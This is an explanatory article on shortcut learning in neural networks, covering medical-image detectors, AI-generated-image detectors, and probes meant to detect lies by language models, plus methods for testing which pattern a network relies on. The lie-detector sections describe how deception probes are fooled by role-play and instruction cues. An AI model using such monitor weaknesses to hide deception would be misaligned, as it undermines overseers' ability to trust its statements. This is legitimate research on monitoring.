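If the discriminative pattern is clear and the network's only alternative is to memorise, more data with the same proportion of counterexamples should eventually be enough, because the number of counterexamples grows while the threshold stays almost fixed. In the worked example with $R = 100$ and $B = 5$, a dataset with 5% counterexamples passes the threshold at about 450 examples. With 1% it takes about 2,400, and with 0.1% about 24,000. In the XOR calculation, the crossing time likewise depended more on the number of counterexamples seen than on the total number of examples. If someone can identify counterexamples, collecting only those would reach the threshold with far less data.

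If the discriminative pattern is noisy and the network can memorise every example, more data of the same mix may not help, because the number of examples the network has to memorise grows by the same factor whichever pattern it relies on. The developer has to change the mix, by adding counterexamples or discarding aligned examples, or make the discriminative pattern easier to detect, for instance by using sharper images or suitable pretraining.

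The share also matters when training is short, as in the theorem of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In that case longer training may help.

More data can't correct a shortcut if none of it contains counterexamples, because every new example either agrees with the shortcut or doesn't contain it. If a hospital marks all its tumour scans and no others, even a million of its scans wouldn't train a network to ignore the mark. Adding a few dozen marked scans of healthy patients might help more than all of those.

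## Which real detectors have relied on the wrong pattern?

Real hospital data contain shortcuts like the marks on the tumour scans. So do the data used for detectors of AI-generated images and of lies told by language models. The evidence is clearest where researchers changed only the suspected pattern or its link with the label. In other cases, the only evidence is a drop in performance on new data, which can have many causes.

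### Other reasons for a drop

A detector's accuracy can fall just because the proportions of the classes change. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones. Its overall accuracy is 80% if half the patients are sick but 72% if a tenth are, even though its accuracy within each group is the same.

For this reason, most of the studies below report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones. A change in prevalence alone does not change the AUROC, but blurrier images or milder cases can lower it.

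Accuracy can also drop because the original score was too high. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) tested six networks on a public collection of brain scans and reported accuracies between 94.5% and 95.6%. But 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. On the 773 test images without duplicates or shared patients, accuracy was only 90.3% to 91.7%. Memorised images are probably enough to explain this drop, but the networks may also have used a shortcut, because almost all the scans without a tumour came from one source. On images from an outside dataset, accuracy varied far more between networks, from 77.6% to 95.0%.

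### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and the hospital of origin

The best-known early case is a pneumonia detector. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The discriminative pattern was the appearance of the lungs, but the hospital system also predicted the label. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images. The pneumonia detector's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

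The researchers then chose subsets of the images to vary the link between hospital and disease. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one system as in the other, the detector did better on new images from those systems but worse at the third. When pneumonia was equally common in both, its performance held up at the third. These results make the hospital of origin a much more convincing explanation than the drop alone would.

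The same problem occurred on a larger scale in COVID-19 detectors, because many developers took their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, found that the AUROC of such networks fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The networks responded to text markers near the edges of the X-rays and to the patient's position. Swapping the markers between images changed the networks' outputs even though the lungs stayed the same.

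### Chest drains and scanners in MedCLIP

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The drain therefore predicts the label, but a detector that relies on it will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. In an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network's AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

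In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They kept MedCLIP's image network fixed and trained 17 linear probes, which are small classifiers, to detect pneumothorax from the network's internal activity at successive depths. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier study.

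Such a gap is hard to interpret. Everyone in the drain group has a drain, so it can't help to rank patients with a pneumothorax above those without. A more informative test would compare patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. A detector that relied on drains would rank many of these pairs incorrectly. Pedersen and colleagues did not report this comparison.

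Pedersen and colleagues' main evidence is how the probes' confidence (the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5) changes with depth. It stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, small local marks affected confidence late in a network, while noise spread over the whole image affected it early. They therefore take the late rise as a sign that the model uses drains. But confidence rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for all patients with a pneumothorax, whether or not they had a drain, so the rise could also come from the disease.

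The drain labels were unreliable too. Another network had produced them for the patients without a pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

Results on a second dataset, PadChest, suggest that the model uses the make of scanner. Two makes each produced about half of the training images, but one produced 219 of the 248 images with a pneumothorax. In testing, the last probe's AUROC was 0.801 for that make, 0.852 for the other and 0.875 for both together. The combined value can exceed both others only if the probe ranks images from different makes better than images from the same make. When a patient with a pneumothorax and a patient without one were both scanned on the first make, the probe ranked the patient with a pneumothorax higher in 80% of pairs. When the patient without one was scanned on the other make, the group sizes imply that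 it did so in at least 94% of pairs.

This result would be expected if the probe used the scanner, but also if the hospital sent its sicker patients to one of the scanners. The estimates are also uncertain, because only 82 test images showed a pneumothorax, four of them from the second make. The study is the weakest of the medical cases because it altered no images and did not test the trained probes on data from another hospital, so it did not measure how much performance falls under distribution shift.

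### Fingerprints of supposedly identical devices

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied four devices of the same model. Broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in the laser left different traces in each device's images. The researchers used scans of 295 people, taken with two of the devices, to train networks to detect peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries in the legs.

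The device was much easier to detect than the disease. A network trained to identify the device reached an AUROC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the artefacts they could identify. It still reached 0.98 when given only a 3 by 3 millimetre square, about 1% of the image, with all six wavelengths of light, and 0.74 when given the same square with only one wavelength. The AUROC for detecting the disease was about 0.77.

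These results show that a network can read the device from the image, but not that a disease detector relies on it. To test reliance, Bender and colleagues chose training sets in which device and disease were linked to different degrees. They measured the link with the phi coefficient $\varphi$, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and $\pm1$ when one determines the other. If both devices and both diagnoses are equally common, the predictivity of the device is

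$$\frac{1 + |\varphi|}{2},$$

or 75% for $\varphi = -0.5$.

A detector trained at $\varphi = -0.5$ did well only on test sets with a link at least as strong in the same direction. Its AUROC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. It tended to diagnose the disease in people scanned with one device and to miss it in people scanned with the other. A detector trained on data without the link performed about equally well on every test set, so the test images themselves did not cause the decline.

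The bias was already visible at $|\varphi| = 0.25$, where guessing from the device alone would be right only 62.5% of the time. At $|\varphi| = 1$, the detector classified everyone on one device as a patient and everyone on the other as healthy. Like the network that used only the corner mark, this detector does no better than chance once device and diagnosis are no longer linked.

Part of this reliance improves predictions because the disease is hard to see in these images, just as the corner mark helps when digits are smudged. But it can lead to wrong diagnoses at a clinic where the spurious pattern is linked to the disease differently.

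This is the strongest of the medical cases, because Bender and colleagues varied the link directly in both training and testing. They obtained similar results with a transformer. However, the two devices were different versions of the same model, and two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart. Correcting artefacts reduced the images' dependence on the device from 0.440 to 0.189, on a scale where 0 means no dependence, but this was still well above their dependence on the disease, which was about 0.04.

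### How compression can separate real images from fake ones

A detector of AI-generated images should respond to traces that the generator left in the pixels. File compression leaves traces too, and both kinds are often invisible. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a number from a quantisation table. Larger numbers give coarser rounding and smaller files. Image networks don't normally receive the file's header, where the table is stored, but the rounding also changes the pixels they do receive. If the real and fake training images have different compression histories, a network can separate them without learning anything about generators.

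Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found an extreme example in a set of 2,000 faces they had used for testing. Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019. Among the first 250 images of each class, which they checked, all the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared another. The numbers in the photographs' table added up to 1,483, compared with 375 in the other, so the photographs had lost much more detail. The table in each file's header was enough to sort the checked images perfectly.

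The best detector they tested had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces. On 80 screenshots it scored 0.456, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.59, so it did no better than guessing. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses real and fake images alike, so the detector may have lost a compression cue. But the screenshots showed different subjects, and at least one came from a much newer generator, which could also explain the drop.

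Singh and colleagues write that they could separate these explanations by re-encoding both classes of faces the same way and scoring them again, but they have not done this. Their study shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that any detector relied on it. The detectors were trained on other datasets, so the difference in compression could have helped them only if they had already learned in training to associate compression with real images.

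### A planted compression bias and six published detectors

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, tested for such associations by compressing each image at quality settings from 100 down to 10 and measuring the change in the detector's score, which is its estimated probability that the image is AI-generated. If compression only destroys the generator's traces, the detector becomes less certain about both classes, so real images score higher and fake ones lower. If the detector uses compression as a pattern, the scores of both classes move in the same direction. To get an overall measure from 0 to 2, they added the average score changes of the two classes at each setting, took the absolute value of the sum, and averaged the results over the settings.

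Researchers first deliberately introduced a bias. They trained three copies of a small detector on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, varying only which images they compressed. They then tested six published detectors on 1,000 photographs and matching images from several generators.

| Detector | Average shift, real images | Average shift, fake images | Overall measure |
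|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: both classes compressed at random | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Planted: only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Planted: only fake images compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

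AIDE reacted to compression as strongly as the detector with a planted bias towards "real". It gave uncompressed photographs an average score of 0.64, which would count as fake at the usual threshold of 0.5. After JPEG compression at the highest quality setting, the same photographs averaged 0.14.

This may be because AIDE learned from ImageNet photographs, which are JPEG files, and from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, which were probably PNG files, a format that loses no detail. Ricker and colleagues suggest another reason: AIDE uses high-frequency detail, and JPEG compression removes much of it. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that uses fine detail is well suited to detecting differences in compression.

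An ordinary robustness test would not have revealed the problem. When Ricker and colleagues compressed real and fake images equally, AIDE's accuracy and AUROC rose on this dataset. The bias harms detection when some images have been compressed and others have not, as on the internet.

All six detectors showed some bias. DRCT, RINE and SPAI reacted more strongly to WebP, another compression format, than to JPEG. All six reacted to rotation, with average shifts of 0.162 for real images and 0.13 for fake ones. These tests manipulate the suspected pattern in the image, so they are good evidence that the detectors respond to it. They don't show how the response arose, because nobody varied the published detectors' training data.

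Singh and colleagues also tested a version of AIDE trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Its AUROC was 0.882 on the faces and 0.629 on the screenshots. The real face photographs were more heavily compressed than the generated ones, so a tendency to call compressed images real would have raised the score on the faces. The difference fits a compression shortcut, though it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

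### When the test set is biased and the detector has no training

Some detectors of AI-generated images aren't trained on labelled real and fake images. Instead, they compute a score with an existing model. For instance, a detector can compress and rebuild an image with a generator's own autoencoder and measure the error, which tends to be smaller for generated images. Such a detector can't have learned a shortcut from labels, but a biased test set can still distort its results.

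In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested two such methods on 800 ImageNet photographs and 700 images from seven generators. The photographs were JPEG files and the generated images were PNG files. One version of the rebuilding method seemed to improve with compression, even though compression removes detail. Its AUROC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 at JPEG quality 50. When they first saved all images as JPEG at quality 95, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and most of the remaining rise came from one generator, BigGAN.

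Saving all images in the same format changed the AUROC on otherwise uncompressed images by at most 0.010, so the format difference had mainly distorted the conclusion about robustness. But the correction was incomplete, because the photographs had now been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images only once.

In the same audit, ordinary technical choices had large effects. Another version of the rebuilding method had an AUROC of 0.911 on BigGAN images when the researchers resized them and 0.528 when they cropped them at their original size. The second method adds noise to an image and assumes that a network's description of a real image will change less than that of a fake one. With one noise level, this assumption was wrong for two generators, and the AUROC fell to 0.408 and 0.445. With weaker noise, it rose above 0.5 for both. The reversal remained after Zhou and Wang gave all images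 the same format, so compression did not cause it.

### Lie detectors that respond to role-play

A language model may state something false even though it gives the correct answer in other circumstances. Researchers try to detect such lies with probes, which predict from the model's internal activity whether it is lying. The discriminative pattern would be a representation of the lie. But the training examples of lies usually come from models instructed to lie, so the instruction also predicts the label.

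von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes on three language models playing 15 characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the same models in their normal role as assistants. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant.

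On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after an instruction to play a character, and every true one came after the assistant's instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers ruled this out by placing both kinds of answer after the character's instruction. The table gives the results for five of the probes, and its last column comes from a separate test of following instructions.

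| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both after the character's instruction | Correct answer breaks a format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
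| The model's reply when asked whether it lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same instruction | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

The probe based on the model's reply about lying went from ranking 90% of pairs correctly to ranking 67% of them wrongly. When the researchers instead placed both answers after the assistant's instruction, this probe reached 0.991, so the drop wasn't simply caused by placing an answer after an instruction that hadn't produced it.

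Whether such a result is an error depends on what counts as lying. Lying is commonly defined as saying something one believes to be false, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs could correctly classify a flat-earther's statement as sincere. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their stricter definition for safety reasons, because a user receives the same false information whether or not the character believes it.

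### Confusing lies with disobedience

The instruction-following test avoids this difficulty because it involves no character. For example, the researchers told the model to answer in square brackets and asked for the sum of 7 and 6. They then compared its internal activity for the correct answer in the wrong brackets with its activity for a wrong answer in square brackets.

On Llama, eight of the nine existing probes scored below 0.4. The worst, at 0.032, rated the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of pairs. The ninth scored 0.956, but it had ranked most of the role-play answers the wrong way round, so this score is not reassuring. Seven of the nine scored below 0.5 on Gemma 3 27B and four did on Gemma 4 31B, so the confusion is common but not universal.

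The worst probe may have scored poorly because of its training data. The honest examples repeated information from the instruction and the dishonest ones contradicted it, so a probe could fit the data by checking whether an answer departs from the instruction. But the training data alone don't determine which pattern the probe uses, because with the same data it scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4.

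Other tests varied how likely the model was to give the false answer or whether a character privately believed it. Each existing probe failed at least one of the three tests, although many passed the other two. All three tests manipulate the suspected pattern directly.

The researchers found further evidence by retraining the first probe in the table with added examples in which the model had to give a wrong answer to obey its instruction. These examples contradict the rule that obedient answers are true. Retraining raised the probe's score from 0.105 to 1.000 on the format test, and from 0.885 to 0.976 with both answers after the character's instruction.

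Some failures are still unexplained. On Gemma 4, the probe based on the model's reply about lying scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction, so it must have relied on some other pattern.

### The wording of the training instruction

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes trained on true statements that follow one of two instructions. For example, one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The same statements follow both instructions, so the instruction alone determines the label and the data contain no counterexamples. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the statements, the model layer and the words whose activity the probe used. The choice of instructions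 accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of statements for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

With the standard pair of instructions, a probe reached an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. On one set, in which models say false things under pressure, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same set. Choosing the best instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results.

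Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive, and that each of several kinds of deception needs its own probe. But their results would look much the same if the probes had learned features of particular instructions that happen to resemble some of the test situations. Their analysis of variance doesn't distinguish between these explanations or count false alarms. They do cite earlier work in which similar probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive, which is easier to explain if the probes respond to something broader than deception.

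When they instead trained a probe on part of each test set and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The models' internal activity therefore contains enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within a set. But a probe could reach the same score by learning a shortcut specific to that set.

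## How can one test which pattern a trained network uses?

The most direct test is to change one pattern in an input, keep the other fixed, and see whether the output changes. Accuracy on counterexamples is weaker evidence, because counterexamples can differ from other inputs in several ways. Attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an input affects the output, are weaker still. The weakest test is to read a pattern from a network's internal activity, since a network can encode a pattern without relying on it.

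### Changing one pattern and keeping the other

A tester can change the digit images with a corner mark in two ways: by switching the shade of the mark, or by replacing a 3 with a 5 or a 5 with a 3. If a network uses only the mark, switching the shade changes every answer and replacing the digit changes none. If it uses only the digit and misclassifies one image in twenty, switching the shade changes no answers, while replacing the digit changes about 90% of them.

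The tester should record the network's output as well as its answer, because a network that has learned both patterns can use the mark even when the mark doesn't change the answer. For example, if the digit contributes 5 to the output and the mark contributes 1.49, switching the mark in an aligned image lowers the output from 6.49 to 3.51 but leaves the answer unchanged.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, ran this kind of test on Waterbirds. They placed the same test birds on both land and water, and varied how many training birds had a mismatched background. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18:

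| Training birds with a mismatched background | Land birds on land | Same birds on water | Water birds on water | Same birds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

The top row is a control. When the background did not predict the label in training, changing it made almost no difference, so the birds are not harder to see on the other background. The bottom row shows that even a network trained without counterexamples used more than the background. A network that used only the background, and recognised it as often as the matched columns indicate, would have scored about 6% on land birds on water and 1% on water birds on land.

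Editing an image can also introduce artifacts that affect the network's output. Le and colleagues studied ISIC, a collection of skin photographs in which 47% of the benign training images contain a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. When they inserted patches into malignant test images, the share that a ResNet-18 classified correctly fell from 57% to 37%. Part of this drop could come from the insertion itself, for instance if it left visible edges. Inserting a neutral patch of the same size would measure that part.

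Sometimes researchers can avoid editing by recording the same object twice. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that digitised the same tissue samples on different scanners. One model's predictions of a gene mutation had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.389 across scanners. The tissue was the same, so this variation had to come from the scanning. Training the model to represent scans of the same sample similarly reduced the coefficient to 0.121.

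Small changes in a score can be due to chance. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap to compare AUROC on clean and altered X-rays, repeatedly resampling the test images and recalculating the difference. Using the same images for both scores removes much of the variation between patients from that difference. The study has 81 combinations of dataset, disease and alteration for each model. If no alteration had an effect, about four of these would still appear significant at the 5% level, so the study also corrects for the number of comparisons.

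### Accuracy on counterexamples

If nobody can edit the inputs, a tester can collect new examples of every combination of digit and mark. The table gives the accuracy of the network that uses only the mark and of the one that uses only the digits:

| | Light mark | Dark mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit 3** | Mark rule 100%, digit rule 95% | Mark rule 0%, digit rule 95% |
| **Digit 5** | Mark rule 0%, digit rule 95% | Mark rule 100%, digit rule 95% |

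The worst-group accuracies are 0% and 95%, although an ordinary test gives both networks the same average.

A network that uses both patterns shows a smaller gap between its accuracy on aligned examples and on counterexamples. Suppose a network classifies every legible digit correctly and uses the mark only when the digit is illegible, which happens in 10% of images. It scores 100% on aligned examples and 90% on counterexamples, so the gap equals the share of images in which it uses the mark. With 50 counterexamples, the standard error of the 90% score is about 4 percentage points, so measuring this gap accurately takes several hundred counterexamples.

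A gap can also have another cause. If the counterexamples came from a different source with messier handwriting, even a network that ignored the mark would do worse on them. The test can also fail to detect partial reliance on the mark. The network with contributions of 5 and 1.49 relies partly on the mark but still gets all four groups right, so it would show no gap.

The counterexamples must be new, because networks can memorise the ones they trained on. Le and colleagues' networks reached nearly 99% accuracy on their training data. On the ISIC test images, the five architectures had average accuracies between 83% and 86%, but their worst-group accuracies ranged from 12% to 42%.

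### Presence of the target or absence of something else

A detector can also rely on the absence of a pattern. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built a test for this problem in multiple-instance learning, where each example is a "bag" of instances, such as the patches of a tissue slide. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance, such as a cancer cell, and negative otherwise. The training data include labels for the bags but not for the instances. Finding a 3 among other digits is one such task.

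In Raff and Holt's test, each instance is a list of 16 numbers. All bags contain random background instances, and positive bags also contain one to four target instances. Every negative training bag contains a bait, an instance whose numbers are all close to −10. Two rules therefore fit the training data, "positive if there is a target" and "positive if there is no bait". In the test data, the bait appears in the positive bags instead. This doesn't affect a detector that looks for targets, but one that relies on the bait's absence ranks every negative bag above every positive one.

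Four widely used types of network, including one with attention-based pooling and a transformer, had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing. An older network, mi-Net, reached 1.000 in testing. It scores each instance separately and takes the maximum, so adding a bait to a bag can never lower the bag's score. The networks that failed combine information from all instances before classifying the bag, so they can use the bait as evidence against a target.

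Passing the test does not prove that a method is sound. A method called SIL, which ignores the structure of the task by design, scored 0.998. In a second test, a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of target, and mi-Net's AUROC fell from 0.999 in training to 0.000 in testing. Raff and Holt compare their tests to those in software development, which can find errors but can't prove there are none. A failure shows that a method can learn from absence when doing so works on the training data. Finding out whether a particular cancer detector has done so requires testing that detector.

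### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that seem to have affected the output. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates how sensitive the output is to activity in a late convolutional layer and enlarges the result into a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the corner of a digit image, the network may be using the mark there.

Such a map shows which parts of the input a network uses, but not what evidence it finds there. The map is hard to interpret when the shortcut overlaps the discriminative pattern or when people can't see the shortcut, as with signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. Inspecting a few maps by eye also doesn't show how common a problem is.

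Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, address these problems with a method called OSCAR. It compares three networks:

- the network under test
- a baseline trained on the same task, with data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the classes
- a network trained to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network. It then uses a linear regression to remove from the other two rankings whatever can be predicted from the baseline's ranking. The correlation between the remainders, called a partial correlation, is high if the tested network differs from the baseline by giving more importance to the regions that reveal the attribute.

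Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on blond hair and gender in CelebA, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the photographs and X-rays, the biased training sets had 10,000 images with only 50 counterexamples. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 for the three tasks. As the researchers raised the share of counterexamples to 40%, the correlation fell to around zero for X-rays and became negative for CelebA. This drop is better evidence than a single high value because it shows that the measure changed with the strength of the shortcut in the training data.

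They also tested the maps by weakening a ResNet-50's activity in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthening it in regions linked to the task. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to other positions, accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the location mattered. On X-rays, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for another network, InceptionV3, it fell slightly. The intervention therefore supports the maps for faces but hardly for X-rays.

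To use OSCAR, someone has to suspect the shortcut attribute and label it, but they don't need to know where the shortcut is. The images must also be aligned, so that a region shows the same thing in each. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a Grad-CAM map tend to have similar values, so the test probably overstates how certain the results are.

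### Why encoding does not show reliance

Suppose two networks each have a last hidden layer containing two numbers, $c$ for the digit and $s$ for the mark, each $+1$ or $-1$. The first network outputs $3c$ and the second outputs $3s$. A linear probe can recover both patterns perfectly from either network's last hidden layer, although each network uses only one of them.

Achara and colleagues found something close to this in real networks. They trained probes to predict gender or sex from the last hidden layer, using test images in which the attribute was balanced across the classes. For ResNet-50 on CelebA, the probe's AUROC was 0.982 after biased training and 0.972 after balanced training. On X-rays, it was 0.924 and 0.909. The biased networks had much lower worst-group accuracy, but their probe AUROCs were only slightly higher. The gap was larger for InceptionV3 on X-rays, where the AUROC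 was 0.877 after biased training and 0.758 after balanced training, so how well a network encodes an attribute sometimes changes along with how much it relies on it.

A powerful probe can compute a pattern that the network does not represent explicitly. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) therefore uses a simple method to predict which medical centre an image came from. It finds the three images that produce the most similar activity in the network and uses their labels.

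### Removing the hospital from a pathology model

A review by Phuntsho and colleagues reports an attempt to remove hospital information from UNI, a model pretrained on tissue images. The AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying the disease. The review credits a 2026 publication by Zhang, but the same figures appear in Zhang and Luber's 2025 paper, *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*.

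Zhang and Luber took 80 breast cancer slides from four hospitals and cut them into small patches. The "disease" task was to distinguish two types of breast cancer. They kept UNI fixed and trained a small network, the adapter, to transform its output. Two classifiers used the transformed output, one to predict the cancer type and the other to predict the hospital. The adapter received the hospital classifier's gradient with its sign reversed, so each training step made the hospital harder to identify.

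The result shows that a classifier can distinguish these cancers well when much less hospital information is accessible, but not whether the original classifier relied on the hospital. The disease classifier trained together with the adapter, so it could have switched to other evidence as hospital information became less accessible. The training and test patches also came from the same four hospitals, so any link between hospital and cancer type would have helped the classifier on both.

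The disease scores are probably higher than they would be in practice. Zhang and Luber kept only the 4,029 patches that another model, CONCH, had assigned to the correct cancer type with at least 80% confidence, which removed many of the difficult cases.

The features may also still contain hospital information. After adaptation, the hospital classifier was right for 21.7% of patches, less than the 30% it would have got right by always naming the largest hospital. This suggests that the classifier had failed, and a new one trained on the same features might do better. Zhang and Luber do not describe testing this. UNI was also one of the more favourable cases among the 11 models. For Phikon-v2, the hospital AUROC was still 0.763 after adaptation.

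Phuntsho and colleagues likewise warn that decoding the hospital from a model does not show that the model uses it as a shortcut. They recommend changing the suspected cue, breaking its link with the label, or comparing the same tissue under different recording conditions. Bender and colleagues ran this kind of test by varying the link between photoacoustic device and disease.

### Looking for the shortcut in single neurons

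Le and colleagues used attribution maps to look for neurons that encode a shortcut. For each neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer, they made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each of $N = 50$ training images and kept only its strongest area, $b_{ij}$. With $m_j$ as the area of the spurious pattern in image $j$, the neuron's spurious score is

$$s_i = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|b_{ij}\cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|}.$$

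A score of 1 means that the neuron always focuses on the spurious pattern, and 0 means that it never does. The score also depends on the pattern's size, since a neuron that responded to the whole image would get a score equal to the share of the image that the pattern covers.

In a ResNet-18 trained on the skin images, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently focused on the coloured patch, some on the lesion, and many switched between them. Disconnecting all neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant images with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Either these neurons contributed little to the error, or other neurons encoded the same information.

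Vision transformers had no clear group of shortcut neurons. Their heatmaps were more spread out, and the average neuron score of ViT-B/16 on the skin images was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for ResNet-18. Yet ViT-B/16 had the lower worst-group accuracy, at 16%, so a low neuron score is not evidence that a network ignores the shortcut.

Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, while the average neuron score fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. The earlier layers still encoded the patch, but the new last layer relied on it less.

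Le and colleagues also searched the whole ResNet-18 for connections that handle the patch. They used training data without patches to choose which 80% of the weights to keep, and removed the rest. Accuracy on malignant images fell from 57% to 49% without a patch and rose from 37% to 45% with one. The network had become less sensitive to the patch but worse at recognising unmarked cancers, so some of the removed connections had been used both to process the patch and to recognise cancer.

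### Auditing the data before training

A developer can look for shortcuts before training a detector. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, describes Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing (G-AUDIT), a tool from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The utility and detectability in its name resemble predictivity and availability. The corner mark would rank high on both. A 7 among the other digits is easy to detect but hardly predicts the label, so it would pose little risk.

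In a set of medical images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest shortcut risks. In health records from a study of stigmatising language, it rated clinical specialty as a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. Checking all the recorded attributes is useful because few people would have suspected image width. But an audit of the data can show that a shortcut is available, not that a network will use it.

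### Shortcuts nobody thought to test

Most of these tests require someone to name the suspected pattern so that they can edit it, label it or record it as an attribute. Those tests would miss a corner mark that nobody had noticed.

A developer can search more broadly for shortcuts by hiding the discriminative pattern. They could cover all four digits in every image with rectangles of the same size and train a network on what remains. The network would reach about 95% accuracy on new images, which would reveal a shortcut before anyone knew what it was. This test finds only shortcuts outside the covered area, so it would miss compression traces inside the digits, for example.

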